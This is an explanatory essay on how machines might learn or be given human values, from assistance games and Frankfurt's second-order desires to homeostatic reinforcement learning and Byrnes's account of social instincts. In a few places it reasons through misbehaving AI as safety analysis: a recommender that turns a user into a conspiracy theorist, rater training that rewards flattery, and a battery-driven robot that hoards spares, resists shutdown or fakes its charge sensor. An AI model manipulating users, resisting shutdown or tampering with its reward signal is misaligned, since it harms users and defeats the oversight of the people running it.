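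There are also limits to what any practical method can guarantee. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a person and an assistant who play repeatedly and must work out what each other's actions mean. Ten possible preferences and ten actions each give $10^{20}$ pairs of strategies. Their algorithms are the first that provably run in a reasonable time and, in the long run, earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief about computation is false. An assistant may do better in a particular game, but even the 63% guarantee is hard to rely on, because it requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm and the assistant to see the true reward after every round.

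Users may still be finding out what they like, and *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) found that an assistant that ignores this can leave them worse off than no help. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects more fundamentally that an assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one. If some values can't be traded off against each other, asking more questions won't reveal an exchange rate between them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let a person's preferences change from round to round, but they assume that the assistant's actions don't affect how those preferences change.

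## Which motives should count when they conflict or change

Nina smokes after lunch on nine working days out of ten. She says cigarettes stopped being much fun years ago and that a walk leaves her in a better mood. She also wants to quit, and would take a pill that removed the craving. One day at noon, she asks the shopping assistant on her phone to order a packet of cigarettes.

A machine could learn what she values from her choices, her mood or her considered judgement. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality with a sensitivity of 1, it will infer from her choices that smoking is worth ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 units more to her than not smoking. If it goes by her mood, it will rank the walk higher, because people can crave what they no longer enjoy. Her considered judgement is also against smoking, but for other reasons, such as her lungs and her children. If a new brand made smoking delightful again,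 she would enjoy it more than the walk but still judge that she shouldn't smoke.

Watching Nina for longer won't show which of these the assistant should serve, because each could be an accurate measurement of something. Choosing between them requires one of the normative assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour.

### What she chooses

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists study what people choose and leave aside what goes on in their heads. On this approach, known as *revealed preference*, Nina prefers smoking and the assistant should order the packet. People give something up when they choose, and a machine that follows their choices can't easily end up meddling in their lives. Many recommender systems follow the same logic and treat whatever users click on most as what they find most rewarding.

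But Nina's choices conflict. She buys cigarettes on Friday and nicotine gum on Monday, and she once paid a hypnotist. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such conflicts are common because people construct preferences as they need them, from more basic values and reasons. On this view, a choice depends on which values a person applies and how she weighs them at the time.

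### What she wants to want

Nina's wish to be rid of the craving is a *second-order desire*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for a want about one's own wants. Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who may both feel torn about taking the drug. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, and can say that the craving moved him against his will. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his distinction suggests that machines could aim to serve the desire the person sides with. Nina's assistant would then help her resist the craving.

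But a desire doesn't gain authority just by being about another desire. Nina might also wish she worried less about her health, which is a desire about her desire to quit, and the series has no obvious end. Second-order desires can also come from shame. A gay teenager in a hostile town may badly want not to be attracted to other boys, and a machine that helped him suppress the attraction would harm him.

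### What she would want if she knew more

Another target is what a person would want with better information. Yudkowsky (2004) introduces this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, and giving Fred box A would not help him much.

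Yudkowsky then extends the idea to everyone. He proposes that a powerful machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together, and that it should act where the results agree. Knowing more probably wouldn't change Nina much, as she already knows that smoking is dangerous. Being closer to the person she wishes to be would change her a lot, and that condition is Frankfurt's idea again.

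Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust such a prediction:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. Perhaps Nina would quit in some versions of her future and not in others.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. If she would resent the assistant for ordering the packet and also for not ordering it, her volition is muddled.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. "You'd rather quit" is a short distance, because she would agree at once.

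When people's volitions are combined, a strong and clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Predictions about what our distant future selves will want should also count more as reasons to avoid an action than as reasons to take one. For example, an 80% chance that they will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow is a reason not to destroy the world's cheesecakes, but it isn't a reason to fill our lives with them.

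Yudkowsky saw the danger of overriding people for their own good. He wrote that friends shouldn't extrapolate each other's wishes past the point where the other person would readily agree, because humans do it badly and like interfering too much. He didn't apply the same limit to a very powerful machine, since one that warned Fred about a fatal wish and then granted it anyway would hardly be helping him. He offered the scheme only as a first step, meant to find out what process people would prefer, and noted that parts of it were already out of date.

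Better information may not improve bad values. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, imagines a narcissist whose preferences remain selfish even after every error in his logic and his facts is corrected. The procedure may also have no single result. Yudkowsky accepts that Fred, after years of study, might design different machines depending on how those years went. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, objects that people can't keep trying to approximate an idealised self for ever, and at some point have to create themselves. Whether Nina becomes a non-smoker depends partly on what she decides, so she may have no fixed idealised self whose wishes the machine could consult.

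### Giving every level a weight

In 2019, Stuart Armstrong proposed a way round a result he had helped prove, that any reward can fit any behaviour. His plan starts with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons that someone makes in their own mental model between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The machine collects these preferences and their strengths by asking hypothetical questions, which are kept short because longer conversations might create new preferences.

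*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, a sympathetic reply, summarises the next stage. The machine sorts the partial preferences by level, placing preferences about other preferences above the ones they concern. It then combines them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level, until it has a single utility function.

Suppose Nina's desire to relieve her craving has a weight of 5, her concern for her health 3 and her wish to save money 1. The desire to smoke outweighs the other two by 5 to 4. If her wish not to be ruled by the craving halves the weight of that desire, the other two outweigh it by 4 to 2.5. If that wish is weak and reduces the weight by only a tenth, the desire to smoke still outweighs them by 4.5 to 4. Armstrong intends both results to be possible, because a vague aspiration shouldn't automatically override a strong desire.

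This is more sensible than letting one level always win, but the outcome depends on how much a second-order wish should change a weight, and we can't learn that by observing Nina. Armstrong hoped such details wouldn't matter much, because people have strong preferences against disasters and any reasonable way of combining their preferences ought to avoid the worst results. He put the chance that the plan could lead to safe AI at a little over 10%.

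### What the machine's job requires

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a machine should follow the standards appropriate to its role, as people expect of a pharmacist or a teacher, rather than look for the preference that is really Nina's. A shop's checkout system would then sell cigarettes to any adult, but a stop-smoking app that Nina had signed up for would not.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an ideal for general-purpose assistants. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, and when a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects the user's values, which can take priority over a passing request, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people and may refuse to harm them. Such an assistant might remind Nina once that she had planned to quit, then order the packet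 if she still wanted it.

They point out that the ratings used to train language models already work somewhat like this. Raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, which concerns how well the model does its job rather than what the rater personally wants.

This is probably the most practical target for a shopping assistant, because people already have a good idea of how shopkeepers and friends should treat a smoker. The original question remains, though, because an assistant can't respect Nina's values without some view about whether quitting is one of them. Somebody also has to set the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them, and don't think the majority should always decide. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but there is a case for giving the copyright holders a veto.

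### Choices that don't fit on one scale

Armstrong's plan ultimately assigns a number to every outcome, as do most methods for learning rewards. Chang argues that some choices can't be represented this way. Someone choosing between becoming a tax accountant and becoming a lumberjack may find the two futures so different that neither seems better. If they were equally good, adding £100 a year to the accountant's salary should make accountancy the better choice, but many people would still be undecided.

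Numbers can't reproduce this pattern. If neither future has the higher number, the two numbers must be equal, so any increase in one puts it ahead. Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, *parity*. Options on a par are very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value overall, and a person can still choose between them rationally.

Chang argues that the problem isn't just a lack of knowledge about the two futures, using the example of a cup of jasmine tea and a cup of rooibos. You can taste both, know everything about how they taste to you, and still find neither tastier, even after a slight improvement to one. The vagueness of the word "better" doesn't explain the problem either, because people can settle a vague case by picking a definition, as when they decide whether a blurry picture shows a bus, and nobody should decide where to place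 a foster child like that. The tea example isn't conclusive, because people can be unsure even about their own tastes. Some philosophers would also say that the futures can't be compared. Either way, the pattern of judgements doesn't fit on one scale.

A learner that measures every option on a single scale will treat a hard choice as a near tie. It will then estimate that the wrong option would leave the person almost no worse off, and it may make the choice itself. That is reasonable when choosing between brands of rice, but alarming when the choice is between careers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single-number rewards for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another.

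A machine can represent hard choices by scoring each option on several values, allowing a range of weights for those values, and ranking one option above another only if it wins under every weight in the range. Suppose accountancy scores 8 for security and 2 for adventure, the forest scores 3 and 7, and security can have a weight of 40% to 60%, with adventure taking the rest. The forest wins when security's weight is 40% and accountancy wins when it is 60%, so the machine ranks neither above the other.

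| Option | Total if security counts 40% | Total if security counts 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Accountancy | 4.40 | 5.60 |
| Accountancy with a small rise (security 8.1) | 4.44 | 5.66 |
| Forest | 5.40 | 4.60 |

The rise makes accountancy better than it was, but neither version beats the forest or loses to it.

Chang would have the machine hand such cases back to people. If a hiring program finds two candidates on a par, one more productive and the other more creative, the hiring committee may commit itself to productivity. The program then raises the weight on productivity just enough to put the more productive candidate ahead, and uses the new weight from then on. In Chang's view, the commitment gives the option value that it didn't have before, so even a perfect prediction of the committee's decision can't replace it. This view of where value comes from is contentious, but the practical advice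 doesn't depend on it, because a person who has to live with a hard choice has a good claim to make it.

### Should a machine inherit what evolution selected?

All these targets start from human attitudes, which natural selection shaped. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask whether this origin discredits those attitudes. They adapt a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone once gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolution may have done something similar with values, by favouring those that helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not they were correct.

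Local versions of the argument target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the habit of ranking our own species first, while global versions target all moral values at once. A global argument wouldn't help Nina's assistant choose between her motives, because selection shaped both her concern for her children and the reward system that nicotine exploits. It would also undermine the idea of telling a machine to follow whatever moral theory is true, since our evolved minds also produced the judgement that it should do so.

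Dale and Saad discuss several replies:

- The argument may prove too much, because evolution also shaped the faculties behind our other beliefs. Its defenders can answer that seeing a predator accurately helped our ancestors survive, whereas there is no obvious reason why knowing moral truths would have.
- Moral facts may depend on human attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do. A different history would then have produced different moral facts, not mistaken people. This gives only partial protection. Someone who thinks that wasting food is always wrong might drop the view on learning where it came from, and then it would fail by the standard of their own informed attitudes.
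- People may be able to correct the values that the argument discredits and keep the rest. The most ambitious global arguments deny this, but they are also the least plausible.
- The argument may justify less confidence in our values without justifying their removal. Dale and Saad favour a "parliamentary" approach to alignment, an idea in which rival moral views share influence over decisions instead of the most probable one taking control.

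The second and fourth replies seem enough to stop a designer from giving up on human values altogether. Local arguments are harder to dismiss, and a designer could use them to give less weight to a motive like vengefulness.

A capable machine might also meet these arguments after its training and change its values. Hiding the arguments is unlikely to work, because the machine could reconstruct them, or notice the gap and infer that somebody had a reason to hide them. Training it to accept the good arguments is also risky. A machine that learned to reject favouritism towards our own species because that favouritism grew out of tribal instincts might go on to reject special concern for friends and family.

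### When the machine can change the person

Nina's preferences will probably change whatever anyone does. If they change only because she learns facts or finds out what she likes, an assistant can aim at what she would want once she had finished learning. But preferences also change through drift, deliberate effort or a hostile environment, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that in these cases the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones.

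The machine itself can also cause the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the MDP to cover this. They add a variable $\theta$ for everything about the person that affects how they judge an outcome, including beliefs and moods. The machine's action $a$ can change the person as well as the world,

$$T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a),$$

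and the same step gets a different reward $R_\theta$ depending on which version of the person judges it.

In their main example, a machine can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob would hate the exposure and score it −100. One step later he is a believer and scores it +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three steps come out as follows:

| Whose preferences judge each step | Expose Bob three times | Do nothing |
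|---|---|---|
| Bob's at that moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 0 |

A machine that maximises satisfaction moment by moment will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because it recovers the early loss by the third step. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning work in nearly this way, since they count each click as it happens. Judging by Bob's final preferences is worse, because the machine then gains from the first step onwards. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the ratings used to train language models. Raters judge an answer after reading it, which rewards answers that win them over by flattery or by hiding information.

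Following Bob's initial preferences gives the right result here, but only because he started out sceptical. If he had started as a believer and later had doubts, the machine would have drawn him back in. Following initial preferences can also make a person miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, but once he is one he will dislike the life and score it −10 at every step. A machine that followed his original ambition would keep him writing anyway.

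Making the machine short-sighted removes the incentive to convert Bob, because converting him brings a benefit only after three steps. But it creates other incentives, such as one to use clickbait, which gets attention at once and loses users' trust later. Only a machine that looks ahead has a reason to avoid clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one that judges by the preferences a person would have developed without the machine. Each objective either allows influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious objective permits only policies that every version of the person considers at least as good as having no machine. It allows nothing in Bob's case. It would let Nina's assistant suggest a patch that eased the craving as well as a cigarette does, but not refuse her order, because the Nina who wants to smoke would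 object.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems welcome. Suppose Nina joins a programme to stop smoking. She hates the first week and scores it −100, but afterwards she is glad of it and scores each week +100. The numbers are the same as Bob's, yet few people would call the programme manipulative. The obvious difference is that Nina, unlike Bob, wanted to change. The model does not separately represent preferences about being changed, and they suggest that adding these might help to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence.

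A machine that can change what Nina wants may also be able to change what she wants to want, so her consent is more convincing if she gave it before the machine began. But relying on that consent lets her earlier wishes override her later ones, which carries the same risk as in Derek's case. If she tells the assistant in March to stop, it has to work out whether she has changed her mind or is only craving a cigarette.

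## Building bodily needs and competing drives into an agent

All the methods so far take motives from people, but a designer can also give a machine its own by writing something like hunger into its reward function. Programmers usually pick rewards by hand, such as 10 for delivering coffee. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proposes deriving rewards from the state of a body instead. *Homeostasis* is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and water within narrow limits. The theory revives Clark Hull's idea that things are rewarding because they reduce a need. Hull's idea dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

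### Eating until full

The agent's body has internal variables $h_1, \dots, h_N$, such as energy and water, and each has an ideal level $h_i^*$, its *set point*. The drive is a number that measures how far the body is from its set points:

$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^N |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\Big)^{1/m}.$$

If an outcome changes the body by $K_t$, its reward is the fall in drive,

$$r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t).$$

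The exponents $n$ and $m$ control how strongly large deviations count. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive for a single variable is its squared distance from the set point. Suppose energy has a set point of 10 and a meal adds 3 units.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The agent has no reason to eat once its energy passes 8.5, because a meal would then leave it further above the set point than it was below. An agent that earned 3 points per meal would keep eating forever. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) cites an experiment in which a plain reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour.

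Nor can the agent profit by starving itself to make the next meal worth more, because falling energy raises the drive and brings a negative reward first. Adding up all the discounted rewards gives

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set points. Keramati and Gutkin proved this equivalence and showed that it depends on discounting. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on where the body starts and ends, so a meal worth 27 now would still be worth 27 after ten more steps of hunger. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same delay cuts the meal's value to about 9.4.

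The formula is very close to potential shaping, a reward adjustment that leaves behaviour unchanged. If the later drive were multiplied by $\gamma$, every policy would earn the same total reward, $D_0$, so the agent would have no reason to eat.

An agent with this reward can also act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an experiment in which animals received a warning signal each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the animals learned to warm up in advance, and the temperature drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early reduced its total deviation from normal temperature.

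In the salt experiment, rats in a bodily state they had never been in before sought a taste they had always hated. An agent that only stored the values it had learned in each bodily state could not reproduce this, because it would have no values for a new state. To match the rats, an agent would also have to predict how the salt would affect its body and calculate the resulting fall in drive at that moment, which one version of the theory allows.

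### When needs compete

The agent can also have a second variable, water, with a set point of 10. If its energy is still 4 and its water is at 10, the meal is worth 27 as before. If its water is at 4, the meal is worth 13.8. At 2, the meal is worth 8.8 and three units of water are worth 29.6, so the agent drinks first. Thirst makes food less rewarding, and Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in animals, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour. In the model, the effect comes from the root in the formula. If the drive were a plain sum of squares, the meal would be worth 27 however thirsty the agent was.

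This drive also favours balance. An agent with a set point of 1 for each value would choose the house halfway between work and the grandparents, although no weighted sum of the values would rank it first. That house, at (0.4, 0.4), leaves a drive of 0.51, compared with 1 for the houses at either end.

The agent may still let one need get worse for a while. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) gives the example of a fever, in which the body moves away from its ideal temperature to clear an infection sooner.

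### One agent or several

An agent can also have a separate sub-agent for each need, instead of combining all the needs into one number. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares the two designs using agents with four needs. Both agents moved around a small grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. Their four internal levels started at 0.5, had set points of 5 and fell slightly with every step, so an agent that stayed in one corner would run short of the other three resources.

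The combined agent used one neural network and the drive formula above, with the same exponents. In the modular agent, four smaller networks each learned from a reward based on one need. Each network $i$ gave every possible move $a$ a score $Q_i(a)$, and the agent took the move with the highest total,

$$\arg\max_a \sum_i Q_i(a).$$

If the food network scores north 5, east 4 and south 0, and the water network scores them 0, 4 and 5, the totals are 5, 8 and 5. The agent therefore goes east, even though each network scores another direction higher.

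The combined agent did better the longer it spent making partly random moves at the start. The modular agent matched or beat the best combined agents with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that competition between the needs makes the agent explore. When the food network outweighs the water network, the agent visits places the water network would not have chosen, and the water network learns from the visit.

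Halfway through the 30,000 steps, the experimenters fixed one level at 20, far above any value the networks had received as input. The combined agent lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. The drive formula may explain part of the difference. A level stuck 15 units above its set point adds 15⁴ = 50,625 inside the root. If it stayed in the combined drive, making up a shortfall of 1 unit in another need would earn about 0.002 instead of 1, whereas a separate reward for that need would not shrink.

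The same team reported similar advantages across a variety of simulated environments in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), and found that modular agents coped well as the number of needs grew. They suggest that this may be why people have so often been described as having several selves. But results from a grid world may not hold for people, and more capable sub-agents might not settle their differences by simply adding scores. The essay *Selection processes for subagents* questions whether the sub-agents in a human brain, if they became much more intelligent and better at communicating, would still jointly pursue what the person would want on reflection.

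### Sharing another agent's hunger

None of these agents had any reason to care about anyone else. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tried to give agents one, starting from experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. In the paper's simplest simulation, one agent has food and its partner has none. Each has high or low energy, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The agent with the food can eat it or pass it to its partner. The simulation ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

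The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Passing food does nothing for the agent's own energy and risks letting it fall, so an agent with only its own drive should always eat. Yoshida and Man then coupled the two bodies:

$$D = D_{\text{own}} + 0.5\, D_{\text{partner}}.$$

If the agent is well fed and its partner is low on energy, passing food now lowers the drive by about 1.5, while the risk to the agent's own energy carries an expected loss of about 0.3. If both are low, eating lowers the drive by 2.9 and passing lowers it by 1.5, so the agent feeds itself first.

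In 20 runs of each version, agents learned to share only when the drives were coupled. Letting an agent see its partner's energy, without coupling, made almost no difference. Agents with coupling alone passed food often and indiscriminately, while those that could also see the partner's energy passed it more selectively, when the partner was low. The pattern was the same when the agent had to carry the food along a corridor. Coupling also led agents to help each other in an open field where an accident could leave either one unable to move until the other fed it.

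Real agents can't read each other's energy levels directly. In a further test, each agent's energy produced an outward "expression", a list of five numbers. The agent trained a decoder to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied it to its partner's expression. In the corridor, pairs survived for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps with coupling and a trained decoder, compared with about 350 when the agent could read its partner's expression but had no coupling. This worked because both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way, which a robot and a person would not.

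The experiments don't explain where concern for others comes from, because the designers wrote it in as the 0.5.

### A household agent with seven values

Human motives also include achievement, pleasure and order, which have no obvious set point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built a simulated household agent, ValuePlanner, that decides for itself what to do in an empty home. They began with Schwartz's ten basic values and reduced them to seven:

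| Schwartz's value | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Hedonism, stimulation, achievement | Kept |
| Security | Split into physical security (eating, resting) and environmental security (keeping the home safe and orderly) |
| Benevolence, conformity | Merged into stewardship, or looking after the home |
| Self-direction | Replaced by enrichment, the satisfaction of everyday routines |
| Power, tradition, universalism | Left out |

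Zhang and colleagues omitted the last three because social dominance, cultural belonging and care for everyone do not arise naturally in the daily life of an agent that lives alone. They merged benevolence and conformity because, with nobody else at home, both mean maintaining the home. They treated self-direction as implicit in any autonomous agent.

Each agent has a "persona", a list of weights for the seven values. A language model proposes a series of goals, such as a clean kitchen or a full cup, then criticises and revises them up to four times. A conventional planning program works out the physical actions for each goal, or shows that the goal is impossible. Each time the agent achieves a goal, the language model reconsiders the remaining ones. For example, an "achiever" that starts the day exhausted sleeps before it pursues any achievements.

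The test used five personas, each with two starting conditions. ValuePlanner gained an average of 17.08 units of weighted value, compared with 7.60 to 11.91 for four other designs based on language models. It also used about 16 kinds of action, compared with 7 to 11 for the others. But its behaviour matched its assigned priorities no better than theirs did (0.80, compared with 0.75 to 0.81). Most of its lead in weighted value came from the rounds of criticism. It gained only 12.42 units without them.

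A language model also did the scoring. Thirteen people who compared pairs of runs tended to agree with it, but a planner that uses a language model to maximise value may partly be learning what language models count as value. ValuePlanner isn't homeostatic in Keramati and Gutkin's sense either. The scoring gives less credit for repeating similar actions, but no level of achievement or tidiness counts as enough.

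### Are satiable agents safer?

The best argument for set points is that they can protect values the designer forgot. The app that filled someone's 12 free hours with exercise and study left no time for friends. With set points of four hours for each activity, it would have stopped at eight hours and left four free, even though its designer had not included friends. This protection depends on modest set points, because six hours for each would still have left no time for friends.

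Satiable agents are also cautious about gambles. At an energy level of 4, a guaranteed meal of 3 units is worth 27, while an even chance of 6 units or nothing is worth 18. An agent that earned a point per unit would be indifferent between them.

But a need that is easy to satisfy today may be hard to guarantee for tomorrow. Suppose a robot faces a 10% chance of a power cut that would empty its battery and raise its drive to 100, and each spare battery it collects halves that chance. The first spare reduces the expected drive by 5 units and the tenth by only 0.01, but without a penalty for collecting spares, the robot always has a reason to take another. A penalty of 0.1 per battery would stop it at six. Satiation limits how much charge the robot seeks, but the designer must separately limit what it may do to protect that charge.

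Being switched off is a similar threat. A robot whose drive rises as its battery drains has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and it has no uncertainty about its goal that would make it defer to them. Setting the drive to zero when the robot is off gives it a reason to switch itself off instead. With a charge of 4, it would gain 36 by doing so and only 27 by recharging 3 units.

The agent may also satisfy the measurement instead of the need. Keramati and Gutkin point out that animals judge food and water partly by taste, before the body has absorbed anything. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount straight into their stomachs. Animals will also work for saccharin, which has no calories. A robot that could alter its charge sensor could make it show a full battery when the battery was empty.

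A useful agent needs a task as well as bodily needs. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that search for a hidden target and are penalised more for inefficient moves as their batteries run down. Such needs limit how an agent does its task, but they don't set a point at which it has done enough. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a fixed bonus for tasty food. A bonus of 15 would keep the agent in the earlier example eating until its energy reached 11. If the bonus were instead for a task that used no energy, it would keep the agent working indefinitely.

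Even a simple drive can lead to behaviour the designer didn't expect. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) evolved tiny controllers for a simulated microbe, giving them no reward but letting them last longer near food. The experiment was meant to show them learning to steer by their sensors, but in the first environment they evolved a constant backward push that happened to leave the microbe just inside the feeding zone. This was harmless there, but Shkolnikov warns that a drive that persists from one task to the next could carry unwanted behaviour with it.

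The most basic objection is that bodily needs don't include any concern for people. A robot with a full battery has no reason to help someone who has fallen on the stairs, and ValuePlanner's designers could remove care for others from its values without affecting anything they measured. Coupling a machine's drive to a person's needs would give it a reason to help, but somebody would have to choose which needs, because a machine that shared Nina's craving would order the cigarettes.

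## Building social instincts into a reward function

The simulated agents that fed each other did so because their designers had made a partner's hunger part of each agent's own drive, but human genes produce concern for others without specifying who those others are. Steve Byrnes sees the brain as a general learner that evolution equipped with innate training signals. He has tried to work out how genes produce this concern, hoping that programmers could give a future AI something similar.

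### Learning and steering

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *learning part*, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out close to random. The *steering part*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs innate reactions and supplies the reward function.

Byrnes argues that every human desire, even the desire for justice, ultimately comes from the steering part. One of his arguments, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), is that if MuZero, a program that learns to play games, always received zero reward, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. The other evidence comes from animals. According to Asterisk, Catherine Dulac's laboratory found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant, and David Anderson's found one that controls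 mating.

Some of this is much better established than the rest:

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Small groups of cells in the hypothalamus drive hunger and, in rodents, some social behaviour | Good experimental support |
| The brainstem has quick innate detectors for things like faces and movement | Good support, though the exact location of some is uncertain |
| The cortex learns from scratch | Disputed, especially by evolutionary psychologists |
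| Learned predictors connect concepts to innate reactions | Byrnes's hypothesis, and he is confident of it |
| One circuit produces both compassion and the wish to be admired | Byrnes's speculation, "oversimplified at best" in his words |

### How could a gene refer to a sad friend?

Suppose Maya's friend Tom texts her that he has lost his job, and she feels awful. On Byrnes's account, her steering part produces the feeling, but only her cortex has learned what texts and jobs are and who Tom is. The cortex stores these concepts as unlabelled patterns that depend on her own experience, and her genes can't specify where a concept will be stored before her brain has learned it. Something therefore has to link the learned pattern for "my friend is sad" to an innate reaction, and Byrnes calls this a *symbol grounding problem*.

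In a related argument from 2022, Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, claimed that genes can't create a fear of death by detecting thoughts about death. Researchers find it hard to locate a concept such as "tree" in a trained neural network, even when they can inspect the whole network. Specifying in the genome how to detect a concept would be harder still, because the genome is set before the brain has learned anything. Turner concluded that many human values must arise indirectly, from simpler innate signals and learning.

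Reactions to spiders illustrate Byrnes's solution. A detector in the brainstem reacts to something small that skitters. A predictor in the learning part of the brain learns to predict that reaction from whatever the cortex is representing, and gradually connects it to webs, the word "spider" and a certain corner of the basement. The predictor's output can then trigger the reaction by itself. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes points out that if only visible spiders brought a negative reward, people would learn to avoid it by closing their eyes. Because the predictor feeds into the reward, just believing that a spider is nearby stays unpleasant.

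Reacting to another person's feelings takes more machinery:

1. Detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about a person". A predictor learns to switch it on from other cues, so Tom's name on a screen is enough.
2. The signal briefly draws Maya's attention away from her own body. For a fraction of a second, her cortex's model of bodily feelings doesn't have to match her own heartbeat or stomach. It settles on whatever fits the rest of her thoughts, which are about Tom, and the result is a representation of misery.
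3. Another predictor has learned which of these representations go with Maya's own displeasure. It responds to Tom's misery as it would to hers.
4. The steering part now receives "I am thinking about a person" and "displeasure" together, which tells it that somebody else is unhappy.

This is much like the food-sharing experiments, where an agent learned to decode its own expressions and then applied the same decoder to its partner's. Byrnes adds that the predictor in step 3 must learn only while Maya is attending to her own body. Otherwise it would learn that Tom's misery doesn't come with any trouble in her body, and would stop responding to it.

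Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special mechanism, because a brain that learns to predict its own rewards will naturally extend those predictions to other people. Byrnes disagrees in *Against empathy-by-default*, arguing that brains easily learn to feel differently about things that are somewhat alike, such as tofu and feta. If Millidge is right, a machine might pick up empathy as a by-product of learning, but if Byrnes is right, it would understand other people's feelings very well and have no reason to care about them.

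### Sympathy and approval

What Maya feels next depends on whether her steering part treats Tom as a friend or an enemy, and on how much the encounter seems to matter. Very roughly, the reward is

$$r = f \times a \times p.$$

Here $p$ is the pleasure that the other person seems to feel, which is negative for displeasure. The factor $f$ is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and $a$ is the bodily arousal that the person provokes. If Tom seems miserable, with $p = -3$, $f = 1$ and $a = 2$, Maya's reward is −6. If a friendly neighbour seems equally miserable but has $a = 0.5$, Maya's reward is −1.5. An enemy's misery gives her a positive reward, because $p$ and $f$ are both negative.

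The same circuit can make people want to be liked. It fires strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face us or says "hey", and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about us. Any pleasure they show is then likely to be pleasure about us, so that is what we learn to seek. Byrnes gives a name to each combination:

| | They are thinking about something else | They are thinking about me |
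|---|---|---|
| Friend | *Sympathy Reward*: pleasure at their pleasure, displeasure at their suffering | *Approval Reward*: pleasure at being thought well of |
| Enemy | *Schadenfreude Reward*: pleasure at their suffering | *Provocation Reward*: pleasure in picking a fight |

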